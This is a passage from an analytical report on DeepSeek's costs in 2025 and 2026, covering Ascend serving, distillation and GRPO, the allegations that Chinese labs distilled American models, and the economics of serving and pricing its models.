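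At full load, each card processed 26,030 new input tokens a second. V4.1 Flash uses 8 billion parameters for each input token, so this is about 420 trillion operations a second before counting attention. On the same basis, V3's training averaged about 340 trillion on each H800. The comparison shows that DeepSeek can get high throughput from the Ascend, but it doesn't prove that the Ascend is the faster chip, because processing prompts is easier than training. DeepSeek also reported 929,600 tokens a second, but that figure includes cached tokens, which the card doesn't have to process again.

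Each card brought in about ¥118 an hour in revenue at off-peak prices. The profit depends on what DeepSeek pays for the hardware. 钛媒体's *DeepSeek开源生产级昇腾推理代码* reports that DeepSeek described the latency and economy as among the best in the world. Confirming that would require testing the same traffic on Nvidia chips.

Training on Ascend chips has been harder than serving. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train R1's successor on them, met persistent technical problems and gone back to Nvidia for training. ChinaTalk suspects that a similar attempt delayed V4. Training is more vulnerable to hardware faults than serving, because one faulty chip can stop a run that uses thousands. Analysts cited in 中财网's *昇腾+DeepSeek实现推理平权 国产AI算力商业化提速* (2026) expect Ascend chips to serve users, which would free Nvidia chips for developing new models.

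Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, are more optimistic. They consider Huawei's software mature and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's chips by 2027 or 2028. But they also report that only a fraction of Huawei's processors and memory stacks meet the intended specification, so Huawei sells the chip in many versions with different capabilities. Better software can't solve a shortage of good chips, and they say DeepSeek still can't buy all the computing power it needs.

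### Did scarcity cause the efficiency?

Many observers think export limits forced Chinese developers to become efficient. In *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, Osmonbekov (2026) quotes Brendan Burke, an analyst at Futurum Group, who argues that Chinese laboratories found more efficient forms of attention because they had less compute, while American laboratories initially just used more. Osmonbekov also reports a rival explanation from US agencies, which accuse Chinese companies of training on the outputs of American models.

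DeepSeek made several engineering choices for V3 that it would have had much less reason to make without the export limits. Because the H800's links are slow, it capped the number of machines each token could be sent to and avoided tensor parallelism, a common way of splitting each matrix between chips. It also gave every chip its own network card to make up for the slower NVLink.

But these measures mostly recover speed that the H800 had lost. The largest saving came from the mixture of experts, which needs less arithmetic but more communication. The H800 calculates at full speed but communicates slowly, which was a reason to avoid that design. A general shortage of chips better explains the choice, because it makes any reduction in total work valuable.

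Many of the ideas also came from organisations with plenty of hardware. Researchers at Google applied mixtures of experts to large language models in 2017 and later developed GShard, the design that DeepSeek set out to improve. Nvidia's own software supported 8-bit training before V3. MegaScale's 55% utilisation shows that a company with more than 12,000 chips can also work hard to use them efficiently. Anthropic has found large efficiency gains despite having far more compute than DeepSeek. Any developer has a reason to save compute if it can use the savings to build a better model.

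Scarce hardware also has drawbacks. The processor blocks that DeepSeek reserved for communication in V3 were unavailable for training calculations, and its attempts to train on Ascend chips took time it could have spent on its models.

Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the Chinese AI company 01.AI, attributes DeepSeek's engineering skill to its origins in quantitative trading, where engineers were used to getting the most out of hardware. In 凤凰网's *DeepSeek直击核心，交出了国产芯片最需要的命脉* (2026), Lee also says that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, visited DeepSeek to ask its engineers for technical advice. The trading background would explain why DeepSeek stood out among Chinese companies that faced the same export limits. The chip shortage probably made efficiency more urgent and influenced which bottlenecks DeepSeek worked on first, but it can't account for the engineers' skill.

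Why these methods were developed matters less to other developers than whether they work on their own hardware. A company with fast links can ignore V3's routing limit and still benefit from 8-bit training, finer overlap of computation and communication, and a mixture of experts.

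## Evidence on learning from stronger models

Distillation lowers the cost of good training examples, whereas the methods described so far reduce the work a model does for each token or the time chips take to do it. A developer collects the answers of a stronger model, the teacher, and trains its own model, the student, to produce similar ones. American companies and officials have accused Chinese developers of doing this with American models, and some see it as a major reason for the low costs.

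### What a teacher replaces

Good training examples are expensive to write by hand. If an expert charged $50 for each worked solution to a hard problem, 800,000 solutions would cost $40 million. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a set of 804,745 examples, most of them generated with DeepSeek's own models. R1's budget includes $10,000 of chip time for creating such data, or just over a cent per example, excluding the wages of the people who checked some of them.

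A teacher also saves a developer the cost of exploration. A model that learns by trial and error has to generate many wrong answers before it finds a right one, and the developer pays for all of them, whereas a student model trains only on the teacher's successful attempts.

Developers often distil their own large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to serve. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes this practice as widely used and legitimate. These developers have already paid for the larger model, or teacher, whereas a company that distils a competitor's model uses a teacher that the competitor paid to develop, usually without the competitor's agreement.

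### Reinforcement learning without a teacher

R1-Zero, the experimental forerunner of R1, is DeepSeek's best evidence that a model can learn to reason without copying examples. DeepSeek trained it with a method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO):

1. The model writes 16 answers to the same question.
2. A program checks each answer and gives it a reward, for instance 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
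3. The algorithm compares each reward with the rest of the group.
4. It makes the tokens in above-average answers more likely and those in below-average answers less likely, while limiting how far the model can change at once.

The comparison in the third step is:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

If 4 of the 16 answers are right, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. GRPO needs less memory and computation than the older method, PPO, because it doesn't train a second model of about the same size to predict rewards. The resulting model isn't necessarily better, though. In DeepSeek's test on a 16-billion-parameter model, PPO did much worse than GRPO with its usual settings but nearly as well after careful tuning.

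DeepSeek used 32 questions per step to train R1-Zero, and the model generated 16 answers to each. That makes 512 answers per step, the batch size assumed in the earlier estimate of its chip speed. Over 10,400 steps, that comes to about 5.3 million answers.

The method depends on the model sometimes succeeding by chance. If all 16 answers are wrong, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has only a 15% chance of getting at least one right answer in a group of 16. This may help explain why DeepSeek's first attempts, with models of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, brought no meaningful improvement on AIME, a mathematics competition. The method worked on models with 32 billion parameters or more.

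Guo and colleagues reported a large gain on AIME for R1-Zero, which had no teacher's solutions to copy. But some of its initial ability could have come indirectly from other models. DeepSeek says V3's pretraining data included web pages with many answers generated by OpenAI's models. It also says the large amount of mathematics and code in the data helped the model produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from.

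DeepSeek therefore repeated the experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B, a mathematics model that Alibaba released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's first reasoning model. After reinforcement learning, the model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version. On AIME 2025, whose problems were newer than the model, the scores were 18.1% and 4.6%. So a model can learn to reason better without having seen text from a reasoning model. The experiment doesn't rule out help from older chatbots such as GPT-4, whose answers were already common on the web.

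### The same model trained both ways

DeepSeek also compared the two methods directly. It trained one copy of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B by reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps, and another on the same set of about 800,000 examples it had used to train R1.

| Test | Reinforcement learning | Distillation | R1, the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 47.0% | 72.6% | 79.8% |
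| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 91.6% | 94.3% | 97.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0% | 62.1% | 71.5% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2% | 57.2% | 65.9% |

Distillation beat reinforcement learning on every test and probably used a small fraction of the compute. The distillation examples average 5,355 tokens, or 4.3 billion in total, and DeepSeek trained on them two or three times. At six FLOP per parameter per token, that takes 1.7 to 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP, or about 1,400 to 2,000 GPU-hours at V3's pretraining speed. The best guide to the compute used for reinforcement learning is R1-Zero, which took 101,000 GPU-hours with the same batch size, a similar number of steps and 37 billion active parameters. The 32-billion-parameter model may have needed fewer GPU-hours, but likely still far more than distillation.

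The comparison looks very different if it includes the compute used to train the teacher. Training R1 took 147,000 GPU-hours on top of the 2.8 million for V3. A company that wanted only a good 32-billion-parameter model and had no teacher would have spent far more by building R1 first.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the result to exploration, since a small model can carry out strategies that it would be unlikely to discover for itself. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) supports this with experiments that compared versions of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model by the share of problems each could solve at least once in many attempts. Reinforcement learning made the model more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve, while distillation from R1 let it solve new ones. This finding applies to the reinforcement-learning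 methods of early 2025 and does not establish a permanent limit.

Distillation can also give a student narrow skills. About three quarters of DeepSeek's examples were mathematics or code. The smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9% on AIME, three times as much as GPT-4o. But it trailed GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, with 33.8% against 49.9%, and scored about half as much on LiveCodeBench. Someone who looked only at the mathematics scores would greatly overestimate what a cheap student can do.

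### Combining specialists in V4

For V4, DeepSeek used distillation to combine its specialist models. *DeepSeek-V4* explains that this replaced the stage in which V3.2 had learned different kinds of task together by reinforcement learning. DeepSeek fine-tuned each specialist on examples from its field and improved it with GRPO. It then trained a single student by on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own answers and the teachers correct it token by token. The student learns to reduce this quantity at each position:

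Σ p(x) × log(p(x) ÷ q(x))

Here p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to token x. The sum is zero when the two agree. Because the student writes the text, it learns how to continue from its own mistakes, which might never appear in a teacher's polished solutions. It also gets feedback on every token, whereas GRPO gives one reward for a whole answer.

DeepSeek calculates the sum over all roughly 128,000 tokens in V4's vocabulary, according to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026). This requires the teacher model's probability for every token, which a developer has for its own models. A company that collects answers from a competitor's chatbot normally gets only the text. V4's method is evidence of skill at distillation, but DeepSeek can't use it in this form on a closed American model.

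This kind of distillation doesn't remove the need for exploration, since DeepSeek had to train every specialist first. Other developers have used similar methods for models such as MiMo-V2-Flash and Nemotron-Cascade 2, so at least the technique carries over.

### The allegations of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude in violation of its terms of service. It counted more than 16 million exchanges, 13 million of them by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek. Anthropic said that DeepSeek had sought Claude's reasoning and used Claude to grade answers, while the other two had concentrated on coding and tool use. It attributed the requests to the companies "with high confidence", based on technical records and, in some cases, corroboration from other businesses.

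Anthropic also claimed that the companies' rapid progress depended "in significant part" on American models. Its evidence covers the companies' requests but does not measure how much their models improved as a result. Anthropic competes with all three and used the accusation to argue for export controls, so this claim needs more support than Anthropic gave. None of the three had replied publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek to a committee of the US House of Representatives, according to Just Security, an online law and policy journal.

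The US government repeated the accusation. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in an April memorandum that distilled models did not match the full capabilities of the originals but sold for less, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). On 8 September the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued a joint advisory that also named Alibaba, StepFun and Zhipu. The agencies described distillation as the core of the six companies' development strategy, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. They alleged that the companies had extracted billions of tokens in millions of exchanges since late 2024.

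The U.S. agencies also called DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure misleading, saying it left out the true cost of data obtained by distillation. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the agencies gave no independent estimate of that cost.

China's foreign ministry called the accusations "groundless" and attributed the country's progress to scientific and technological self-reliance, Osmonbekov reported. None of the six companies answered requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

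*DeepSeek-R1* says that V3's base model was trained only on ordinary web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data, and that DeepSeek did not deliberately add text generated by OpenAI's models in the last phase of pretraining. These statements don't cover V3's post-training. R1 reused some of V3's post-training data, so any influence from outside models there could have reached R1 too. For V4, DeepSeek says it filtered out mass-produced automatic text from the web. Late in pretraining, it also added examples of models using tools to carry out tasks, but it doesn't identify their source in its description of the data.

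### Does distillation explain the low cost?

Of the American models named in the advisory, only some of the GPT-4 variants came out early enough to have helped the original V3 or R1. SecureWorld lists Claude 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5, Grok 4, previews of Gemini 2.5 and several variants of GPT-4. Claude 3.7 came out in February 2025, a month after R1, and the other Claude models, Gemini 2.5, GPT-5 and Grok 4 followed between March and September.

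The agencies may have meant later versions as well, since DeepSeek updated both models during 2025. But the $5.6 million figure is for the original V3. Even if the distillation began in late 2024, as alleged, it came too late to explain much of V3's pretraining, because DeepSeek gives July 2024 as the base model's knowledge cutoff. Distillation of GPT-4 could still have helped with V3's post-training.

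The dates fit better for Moonshot, which the agencies said used GPT-4o for Kimi K2 and Claude Fable 5 for K3. GPT-4o was more than a year old when K2 came out, and Fable 5 already existed when K3 launched, because Moonshot compared the two models at the launch.

The quantity of data also matters. The table below assumes that each exchange with Claude was 5,355 tokens long, the average for an example in R1's training set. It compares every quantity with V3's 14.8 trillion pretraining tokens.

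| Company | Alleged exchanges | Estimated tokens | Share of V3's pretraining tokens | Compared with R1's 804,745 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 0.8 billion | 0.005% | 0.2 times as many |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 18 billion | 0.12% | 4 times as many |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 70 billion | 0.5% | 16 times as many |

These amounts are tiny compared with pretraining. The table's exchange length is a guess, and coding tasks can involve much longer texts, but even at 100,000 tokens per exchange DeepSeek's total would be only 0.1% of V3's pretraining tokens. DeepSeek itself would have supplied much of that text. Anthropic could count only the Claude use it detected, so the total from all American models was probably larger. But DeepSeek would have needed about 276 million exchanges of the length assumed in the table to supply a tenth of V3's pretraining tokens.

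For post-training, the same amounts could be very useful. About 800,000 examples were enough to turn a 32-billion-parameter model into a strong reasoner, and Moonshot and MiniMax allegedly collected several times that many exchanges. Even DeepSeek's alleged 150,000 exchanges could matter if it used them for grading. DeepSeek trained the model that judged R1's helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of answers, so a modest number of Claude's judgements could train a grader that then scored millions of answers. It is unclear how many of the alleged exchanges the companies used.

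Distillation in post-training can't explain why V3's final training run was cheap, because almost all of the $5.6 million went to pretraining. A teacher model's answers would not have reduced the arithmetic in that stage or made the chips faster. In DeepSeek's tests, V3's base model was also competitive with Llama's before any post-training. A teacher doesn't shrink the KV cache or reduce the arithmetic needed to serve a token either. It could make the finished model better for the same money, which would make the cost look low for the model's capability.

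The agencies are right that the $5.6 million leaves out the cost of data. How much to add depends on what "true cost" means. At $20 per million output tokens, the price of Claude Opus 5.5, the 0.8 billion tokens in DeepSeek's row would cost about $16,000. Hiring people to write equally good examples could cost millions, and developing a comparable teacher model would cost far more. That development cost is a fair measure of what a follower avoids spending, but it would be wrong to add all of it to V3's budget, because the teacher's owner also uses it to serve customers.

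### When a cheap model needs an expensive teacher

Suppose a leading company spends $500 million to develop a model, and ten followers then use it as a teacher and spend $10 million each to nearly match it. Each follower reports a fiftyfold saving, but the eleven companies have spent $600 million in total, an average of about $55 million. The followers' saving is real and other followers can easily repeat it, but it depends on someone paying for the first model. A company that wants to surpass every existing model has no outside teacher for the abilities that would put it ahead.

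A leading company can still distil its own models. It can turn a large, slow model into a cheaper one for customers, or combine specialist models as DeepSeek did for V4. These methods make a model's abilities cheaper to use, but the company still has to pay to develop them.

A student model can surpass its teacher, because it can learn from several teachers with different strengths and then improve through reinforcement learning. DeepSeek left reinforcement learning out of its distilled models, although it expected a substantial benefit from it. It also concluded that going beyond the limits of human intelligence might still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. Distillation can therefore save a follower money on the starting point for its own research, but not on the research that comes after.

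DeepSeek released R1's parameters and six smaller models that it distilled from R1 using base models from Alibaba and Meta. Any developer trying to catch up can now train a model on R1's outputs without access to a closed American service, though this can only bring the model up to the level of the best open one.

If American companies manage to block distillation, a much longer lag between the leading models and later Chinese ones would suggest that Chinese developers had relied heavily on it. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro, released a month after the advisory, had a shorter lag than K3, but it came out too soon to test this, because Moonshot could have collected its training data before any new restrictions took effect.

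## Serving costs and prices in deployed systems

List prices are public, but providers rarely disclose what it costs them to serve a model. DeepSeek has published operating figures for one day in early 2025, engineers elsewhere have measured how fast its V4 models run, and other companies sell the same models at their own prices. Comparing these figures gives a rough idea of how far low prices reflect low serving costs.

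### How a provider lowers the cost of a token

A mixture-of-experts model is cheap to serve only when many users share it. With DeepSeek-V3, the provider has to process about 3,200 tokens together for each routed expert to receive 100 tokens. Few machines have enough memory to hold both the whole model and that many conversations.

DeepSeek spread the model's experts over many chips. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* describes groups of 32 chips for processing prompts and 144 for generating answers. In a group of 144, each chip holds only about two experts per layer, which leaves most of its memory free for users' KV caches, and each expert receives tokens from the whole group. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025), a report by the team behind the open-source serving program SGLang, compared this layout with a simpler one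 in which every two machines ran their own copy of V3. With DeepSeek's layout, batches were about four times as large and each machine generated 5.2 times as many tokens.

The chips in a group have to wait for the busiest one, so DeepSeek spreads the load by storing extra copies of the most heavily used experts. It also uses separate machines for prompts and answers, because on a shared machine a long prompt interrupts the answers being written for other users. One machine reads the prompt, builds the KV cache and sends it to another, which writes the answer. The provider can then choose different hardware for each job, with fast arithmetic for prompts and a large, fast memory for answers.

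Many prompts begin with text the model has already processed, such as the earlier part of a conversation. The provider can keep the KV cache for that text and reuse it instead of repeating the calculation. Caching matters most for agents, programs that send a growing record of their work back to the model at every step. In DeepSeek's average request of December 2026, 97.2% of the input was cached. At V4.1 Flash's off-peak prices, that request's input costs about 0.07 cents. Without caching, it would cost 1.5 cents, 21 times as much.

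Demand also varies over the day, and idle chips cost almost as much as busy ones. The Decoder reported that in early 2025 DeepSeek used all its serving machines during the day and moved some to research and training at night. Since August 2026 it has also charged half price outside peak hours. DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* defines the peak as 01:00 to 04:00 and 06:00 to 10:00 UTC on weekdays, the morning and afternoon of the Chinese working day. The peak price applies for only 35 of the 168 hours in a week, and American offices never pay it during their working day.

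### Fast answers or many answers

Larger batches make each user wait longer for the next token. The chips do more arithmetic and read more KV caches at each step, so each step takes longer, although it produces more tokens in total. A provider therefore has to balance the speed each user gets against the number of users it serves at once.

LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) measured several such points on Nvidia's H20 chips. The costs in the last column below are based on a rent of $2 an hour per chip, which DeepSeek assumed for its H800s. H20s may well rent for a different amount, so the differences between rows are more reliable than the dollar figures.

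| V4-Pro set-up | Users per chip | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second per chip | Chip cost per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One user on an eight-chip machine | 1/8 | 271 | 34 | $16.40 |
| High output | 16 | 36 | 584 | $0.95 |
| High output, 4,000-token texts | 32 | 22 | 703 | $0.79 |
| High output, million-token texts | 4 | 44 | 177 | $3.13 |

The single user gets answers more than seven times as fast as a user in the second row, at 17 times the cost per token. Slowing the service further, from 36 to 22 tokens a second, lowers the cost by only about 17%.

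Long texts are expensive to serve even with V4's compressed cache, because fewer conversations fit on each chip. Generating a token after a million tokens costs about four times as much as generating one after 4,000. DeepSeek charges the same output price for both, so customers with short texts partly subsidise those with long ones, although long prompts also bring in more from input charges.

### DeepSeek's 545% margin

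At the start of March 2025, DeepSeek published the serving costs of V3 and R1 for one 24-hour period. According to Lee, in *Are frontier labs making 80+% gross margins on LLM inference?*, it used 1,814 H800 chips on average, or 226.75 machines with eight chips each. The models processed 608 billion input tokens, 56.3% of them from the cache, and wrote 168 billion. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025) lists the R1 prices that DeepSeek used to calculate its theoretical revenue. The whole calculation is short:

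cost = 226.75 machines × 8 chips × 24 hours × $2 = $87,072

| Tokens | Quantity | Price per million | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 342 billion | $0.14 | $48,000 |
| Fresh input | 266 billion | $0.55 | $146,000 |
| Output | 168 billion | $2.19 | $368,000 |
| Total | 776 billion | | $562,000 |

margin = ($562,027 − $87,072) ÷ $87,072 = 545%

The 545% is profit as a percentage of cost. Companies usually report gross margin, which is profit as a percentage of revenue, and on that basis the figure is 84.5%.

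DeepSeek earned less than the theoretical $562,027 that day because its website and app were free, V3 cost much less than R1, and customers got a discount at night. Capital Brief's *China's DeepSeek reveals massive 'theoretical' margins* quotes the company as saying that actual revenue was "substantially lower". DeepSeek didn't give the actual figure, but it needed only 15.5% of the theoretical amount to cover the cost of the chips. If half the tokens had come from paying customers, and they had paid half of R1's prices on average, revenue would have been about $140,000, which is 61% above that cost.

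The cost estimate is more reliable, though it is also a calculation, based on an assumed rent. Lee thought that the similar H100 cost about $1.75 to $2.50 an hour on a long contract at the time. At $2.50, the theoretical margin would still be 416%. DeepSeek also lowered its costs by moving machines to other work at night. It needed 2,224 chips at the busiest time, and a provider that had to pay for all of them around the clock would have spent 23% more.

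The calculation leaves out staff, research and training. Serving had already cost more than V3's final training run, since at $87,072 a day it took about 64 days to match that run's $5.6 million.

LMSYS tested whether others could serve the model this cheaply. Using 12 machines with eight H100s each, it came within 5.6% of DeepSeek's published speed for processing prompts and 6.6% for generating answers. These comparisons were partly simulated, because they assumed perfectly even use of the experts and imitated the effect of multi-token prediction. In a test without simulated multi-token prediction, each machine generated about 22,300 tokens a second. LMSYS estimated the cost at $0.20 per million tokens, about a fifth of what DeepSeek charged for V3.

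That $0.20 covers only the machines that generate output. DeepSeek's users sent about 1.6 uncached input tokens for every output token, and at the speeds LMSYS measured, processing that input would add about $0.13, bringing the total to $0.33, about a third of V3's output price. vLLM, another open-source serving program, reached 2,200 tokens a second per H200 chip with DeepSeek's models, so the efficiency does not depend on one team's software. The main requirement is enough traffic to keep a dozen or more machines busy.

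### List prices from April to December 2026

When DeepSeek released its V4 preview in April 2026, it charged far less for output than American developers did. The prices below, in dollars per million tokens, come from The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* and Willison.

| Model | Fresh input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | $0.14 | $0.28 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.74 | $3.48 |
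| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $1.00 | $5.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $2.00 | $12.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | $2.50 | $15.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $3.00 | $15.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $5.00 | $25.00 |
| GPT-5.5 | $5.00 | $30.00 |

How much a customer saved depended on the mix of input and output tokens. V4-Pro's output cost 71% less than Gemini 3.1 Pro's, but its input cost only 13% less. A customer who sent 50,000 uncached input tokens and got back 1,000 would have paid about 9.1 cents for V4-Pro and 11.2 cents for Gemini, a saving of 19%. With 1,000 tokens in and 10,000 out, the saving would have been 70%. These figures assume that both models need the same number of tokens for the job, which is often untrue.

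DeepSeek then changed its prices several times:

| Date | Model | Fresh input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | V4-Pro at launch | $1.74 | $3.48 |
| May | V4-Pro with 75% discount | $0.435 | $0.87 |
| From 16 August | V4-Pro, off-peak / peak | $0.66 / $1.32 | $1.98 / $3.96 |
| April | V4-Flash at launch | $0.14 | $0.28 |
| From 16 August | V4-Flash, off-peak / peak | $0.22 / $0.44 | $0.66 / $1.32 |
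| From 10 September | V4.1 Flash, off-peak / peak | $0.15 / $0.30 | $0.60 / $1.20 |

The discount on V4-Pro was due to end on 31 May. Architects' Tech Alliance's *DeepSeek Slashes Prices Permanently, Cutting Model Costs to Near‑Zero* reported that DeepSeek had made the discount permanent, but it lasted only until August. Rai (2026), in *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times*, described the new peak rates as more than four times the old ones. For V4-Pro, most of the increase came from the discount ending. Its peak price was lower than its launch price for input and only 14% higher for output.

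V4-Flash became more expensive. According to *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*, its peak price in August was higher than the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, which OpenAI had just cut by 80% to $0.20 for input and $1.20 for output. Luna may not be as capable, but DeepSeek was no longer clearly the cheapest choice for small models during Chinese working hours.

DeepSeek lowered its prices again with V4.1 Flash, saying that the new design let it serve more users at a lower cost and that it was passing on the savings (DeepSeek, 2026). The new model also scored higher than V4-Pro in DeepSeek's tests, so customers were getting more for their money. But DeepSeek's cheapest output cost about twice as much off-peak at the end of the year as in April.

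### What other hosts charge

A company that hosts V4's open weights has no training costs to recover, so its price is a fairly good guide to the cost of serving, as long as it isn't selling at a loss to attract customers.

Other hosts charge less than DeepSeek for V4-Flash. Doubleword, which specialises in non-urgent work, listed the July version at $0.09 for input and $0.18 for output, and half as much for output delivered within 24 hours. DeepSeek's off-peak price for output was $0.66. On 4 December, the marketplace OpenRouter listed V4-Flash at $0.045 and $0.27, according to overfeed.news' *DeepSeek cuts V4 Flash input price by 65.4%* (2026). The article treats this as DeepSeek's price, but DeepSeek had retired the model in September, so it was presumably another host's.

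The December price for output is almost the same as DeepSeek's launch price of $0.28. The launch price therefore probably covered the cost of serving, though perhaps not from the first day, because serving software improves quickly after a release. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) reports that V4-Pro's output per unit of electricity rose about 1.7-fold in six weeks on the same Nvidia B200 hardware.

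V4-Pro's discounted price was probably much closer to cost. LMSYS's fastest set-up for reading prompts handled 8,450 tokens a second per machine, or $0.53 per million at $2 per chip-hour. Adding the output costs from its tests gives a rough comparison:

| V4-Pro, per million tokens | Fresh input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated cost on fully loaded H20s | $0.53 | $0.79 to $0.95 |
| DeepSeek's discounted price | $0.435 | $0.87 |
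| Lowest OpenRouter price in November | $0.495 | $0.99 |
| DeepSeek's off-peak price from August | $0.66 | $1.98 |

The OpenRouter price comes from overfeed.news' *DeepSeek AI Updates Pricing for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 Amid Official Release* (2026). On H20s at this rent, the discount would have left DeepSeek with little or no profit even if its chips were never idle. The August price leaves a clear margin on output. Output costs less on newer hardware. Shan and colleagues put the cost at $0.156 on Nvidia's GB300, a system with 72 closely linked chips, when each user gets 50 tokens a second. American hosts can use that system, but US export rules keep Nvidia's most advanced chips out of China.

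A single price quote from a host may not reflect its costs. OpenRouter's output price for V4.1 Flash moved between $0.108 and $0.60 within ten days in November, and costs cannot have changed that fast. Hosts were probably cutting prices to fill spare capacity, or the tracker was switching between hosts. Doubleword charged exactly DeepSeek's peak price for V4-Pro, so hosts sometimes base their prices more on DeepSeek's price list than on their own costs.

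### Why Chinese prices are low

UBS estimated in July 2026 that Chinese developers often charged 10% to 20% of foreign prices and still made gross margins of 20% to 40%. Li (2026), in *China's AI models are closing the gap with overseas rivals*, reports these estimates but not the calculations behind them. If both ranges are right, serving a Chinese model costs between 6% and 16% of the price of a foreign one.

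The Hong Kong listings give some support for the margins. In the first nine months of 2025, MiniMax kept 28% of its revenue after paying for serving. Zhipu kept 67% in the first half of the year, well above UBS's range.

Thinner margins can explain only a small part of the price gap. Epoch AI's figures imply that Anthropic kept about 40% of its revenue in 2025 after paying for serving. A company that accepted 20% instead could cut its prices by a quarter, but UBS puts the price gap at five- to tenfold. On these numbers, a Chinese provider's cost per token would have to be between about a tenth and a quarter of Anthropic's. The figures come from different years, and American margins may have risen since, which would narrow the cost gap.

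Lower costs therefore probably explain most of the gap, and the designs and serving methods of DeepSeek's models are a plausible reason for them. But a low cost per token can also mean a smaller, less capable model. UBS thinks that Chinese models use up to about 10% of their parameters at a time, compared with 15% to 30% for some American ones. American developers rarely publish such numbers, however, and cost depends on the number of active parameters rather than their share of the total. UBS also estimates that leading Chinese providers keep their chips more than 70% utilised, compared with an industry level of 40% to 50%, which would lower the cost per token by roughly a third.

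Cheaper electricity makes little difference to serving costs. Shan and colleagues give the total draw of a B200 as 2.17 kilowatts, including the data centre's overheads, which would cost 22 cents an hour at an assumed 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Even if Chinese electricity cost half as much, the saving would be only 11 cents an hour, about 5% of a $2 hourly rent.

Slower service was a better explanation in early 2025, when DeepSeek's users received about 20 to 22 tokens a second. It doesn't fit the end of 2026, when V4.1 Flash generated about 138 tokens a second on Huawei chips.

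**Subsidy** is the hardest to measure. DeepSeek's free app is subsidised, since other income or investors have to pay for its chips, and V4-Pro's discount may have been a subsidy too. Both could become harder to sustain. Rai reported in August that DeepSeek was raising money and preparing to go public, and that its founder would have to weigh investors' expectations against the cost of expanding.

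### When a provider runs out of chips

A low price is of little use to customers who can't get access. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026 and stopped accepting new subscribers within days. ABC News' *China's new AI model halts new subscriptions as demand swamps capacity* (2026) quotes the company as saying that 48 hours of demand had brought it close to its limits. Moonshot gave priority to existing subscribers and promised to admit new ones in batches as it added capacity.

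Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, said Moonshot did not have enough chips for the surge, but thought the main reason was that it had underestimated K3's popularity. He also called the model very demanding to run. K3 uses about twice as many parameters per token as V4-Pro, so the same chips can do the arithmetic for only about half as many tokens, leaving attention aside.

DeepSeek used prices to deal with similar pressure. It said its August increase was meant "to allocate resources more reasonably", and the half-price hours encourage customers to move work to quieter times. It also limited each customer to 500 simultaneous requests for V4-Pro, compared with 2,500 for V4-Flash. Other hosts' low prices for V4-Flash suggest that DeepSeek could have covered its costs without raising that model's price. A shortage of chips is a better explanation for the increase, and UBS also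 considered computing capacity the main constraint on Chinese providers.

Open weights can relieve such a shortage, because customers can go to a host with spare chips or run the model themselves. But the newer models need larger machines. Yotta Labs (2026), which rents computing capacity to customers, says that V4-Flash ran on two H200 chips, while V4.1 Flash needs eight in practice.

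## Independent tests of the cost of a completed task

A customer who wants a program fixed or a document analysed pays for every token the model uses on the way, including the tokens in failed attempts. Models differ widely in how much they write and how often they succeed, so a price list can't show which one is cheaper to use. A better measure is:

cost per solved task = (tokens used × price per token) ÷ success rate

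Suppose one model costs $1 per million tokens, uses 60,000 tokens per attempt and succeeds 40% of the time. Another costs $4 per million tokens, uses 12,000 per attempt and succeeds 80% of the time.

first model: 6 cents per attempt ÷ 0.4 = 15 cents per solved task

second model: 4.8 cents per attempt ÷ 0.8 = 6 cents per solved task

The first model's tokens cost a quarter as much, but its solutions cost 2.5 times as much.

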